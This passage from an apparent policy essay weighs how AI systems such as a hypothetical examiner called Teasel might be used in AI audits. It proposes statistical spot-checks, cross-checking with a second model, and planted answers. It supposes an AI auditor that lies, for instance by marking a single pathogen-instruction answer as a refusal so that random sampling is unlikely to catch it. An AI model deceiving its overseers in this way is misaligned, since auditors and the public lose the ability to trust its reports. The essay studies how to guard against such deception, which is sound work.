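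Such a standard might not apply to licensed accountants, because the law's exemption for them also covers independence rules that the agency adds later. The agency would therefore also need to raise the matter with the accountancy board.

### A tool, a narrow accreditation or no role at all

A regime could exclude AI systems from auditing altogether. The best reason to do so is that nobody can yet rule out that an AI examiner is lying, and METR's doubts about its own analysis agents make this worry more than theoretical. But people alone could not have read the Hugging Face evidence in time to be useful, and auditors with a deadline might use AI anyway without disclosing it, which would be worse than using it under supervision.

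Another option is to allow AI only as a tool under an accredited human who answers for the result. This fits existing law and puts a person's reputation at stake, but that person may have no practical way to disagree with the AI. If Teasel hands Ruth Amory a thousand pages on Friday for a report due on Monday, her signature adds very little. The accreditor could require her to record which raw evidence she examined herself and what she changed, and could treat a long run of reports with no changes as a warning.

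A third position is that regimes should accredit systems like Teasel for particular tasks. This suits work whose results someone else can check easily, such as whether an attack on a test server succeeded, or how many of 10,000 answers contained a refusal. When counting refusals, Teasel could submit all its marks before anyone chose which ones to check. If a human then re-marked 300 at random and found no errors, the accreditor could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent. Evaluation awareness would not help Teasel here, because even the accreditor would not know which answers it would check until the marking was done.

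The same check would rarely catch a single well-chosen lie. If only one of the 10,000 answers contained real instructions for making a pathogen, and Teasel marked it as a refusal, a random sample of 300 would have only a 3 per cent chance of including it. An overall error rate is good evidence about averages, but many of the worst risks in an AI audit depend on a single answer.

For now, AI should mostly remain a tool under an accredited human. Narrow accreditation makes sense for counting and for results that anyone can reproduce, but AI should have no part in the final decision to certify. When a single answer could decide the audit, Marlpit should give all 10,000 answers to a second, unrelated model and have Amory read every answer that either model flags. The two models will probably miss some of the same answers because they will have learned from much the same text. Before relying on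 the pair, the accreditor should use planted answers to measure how often both models miss one.
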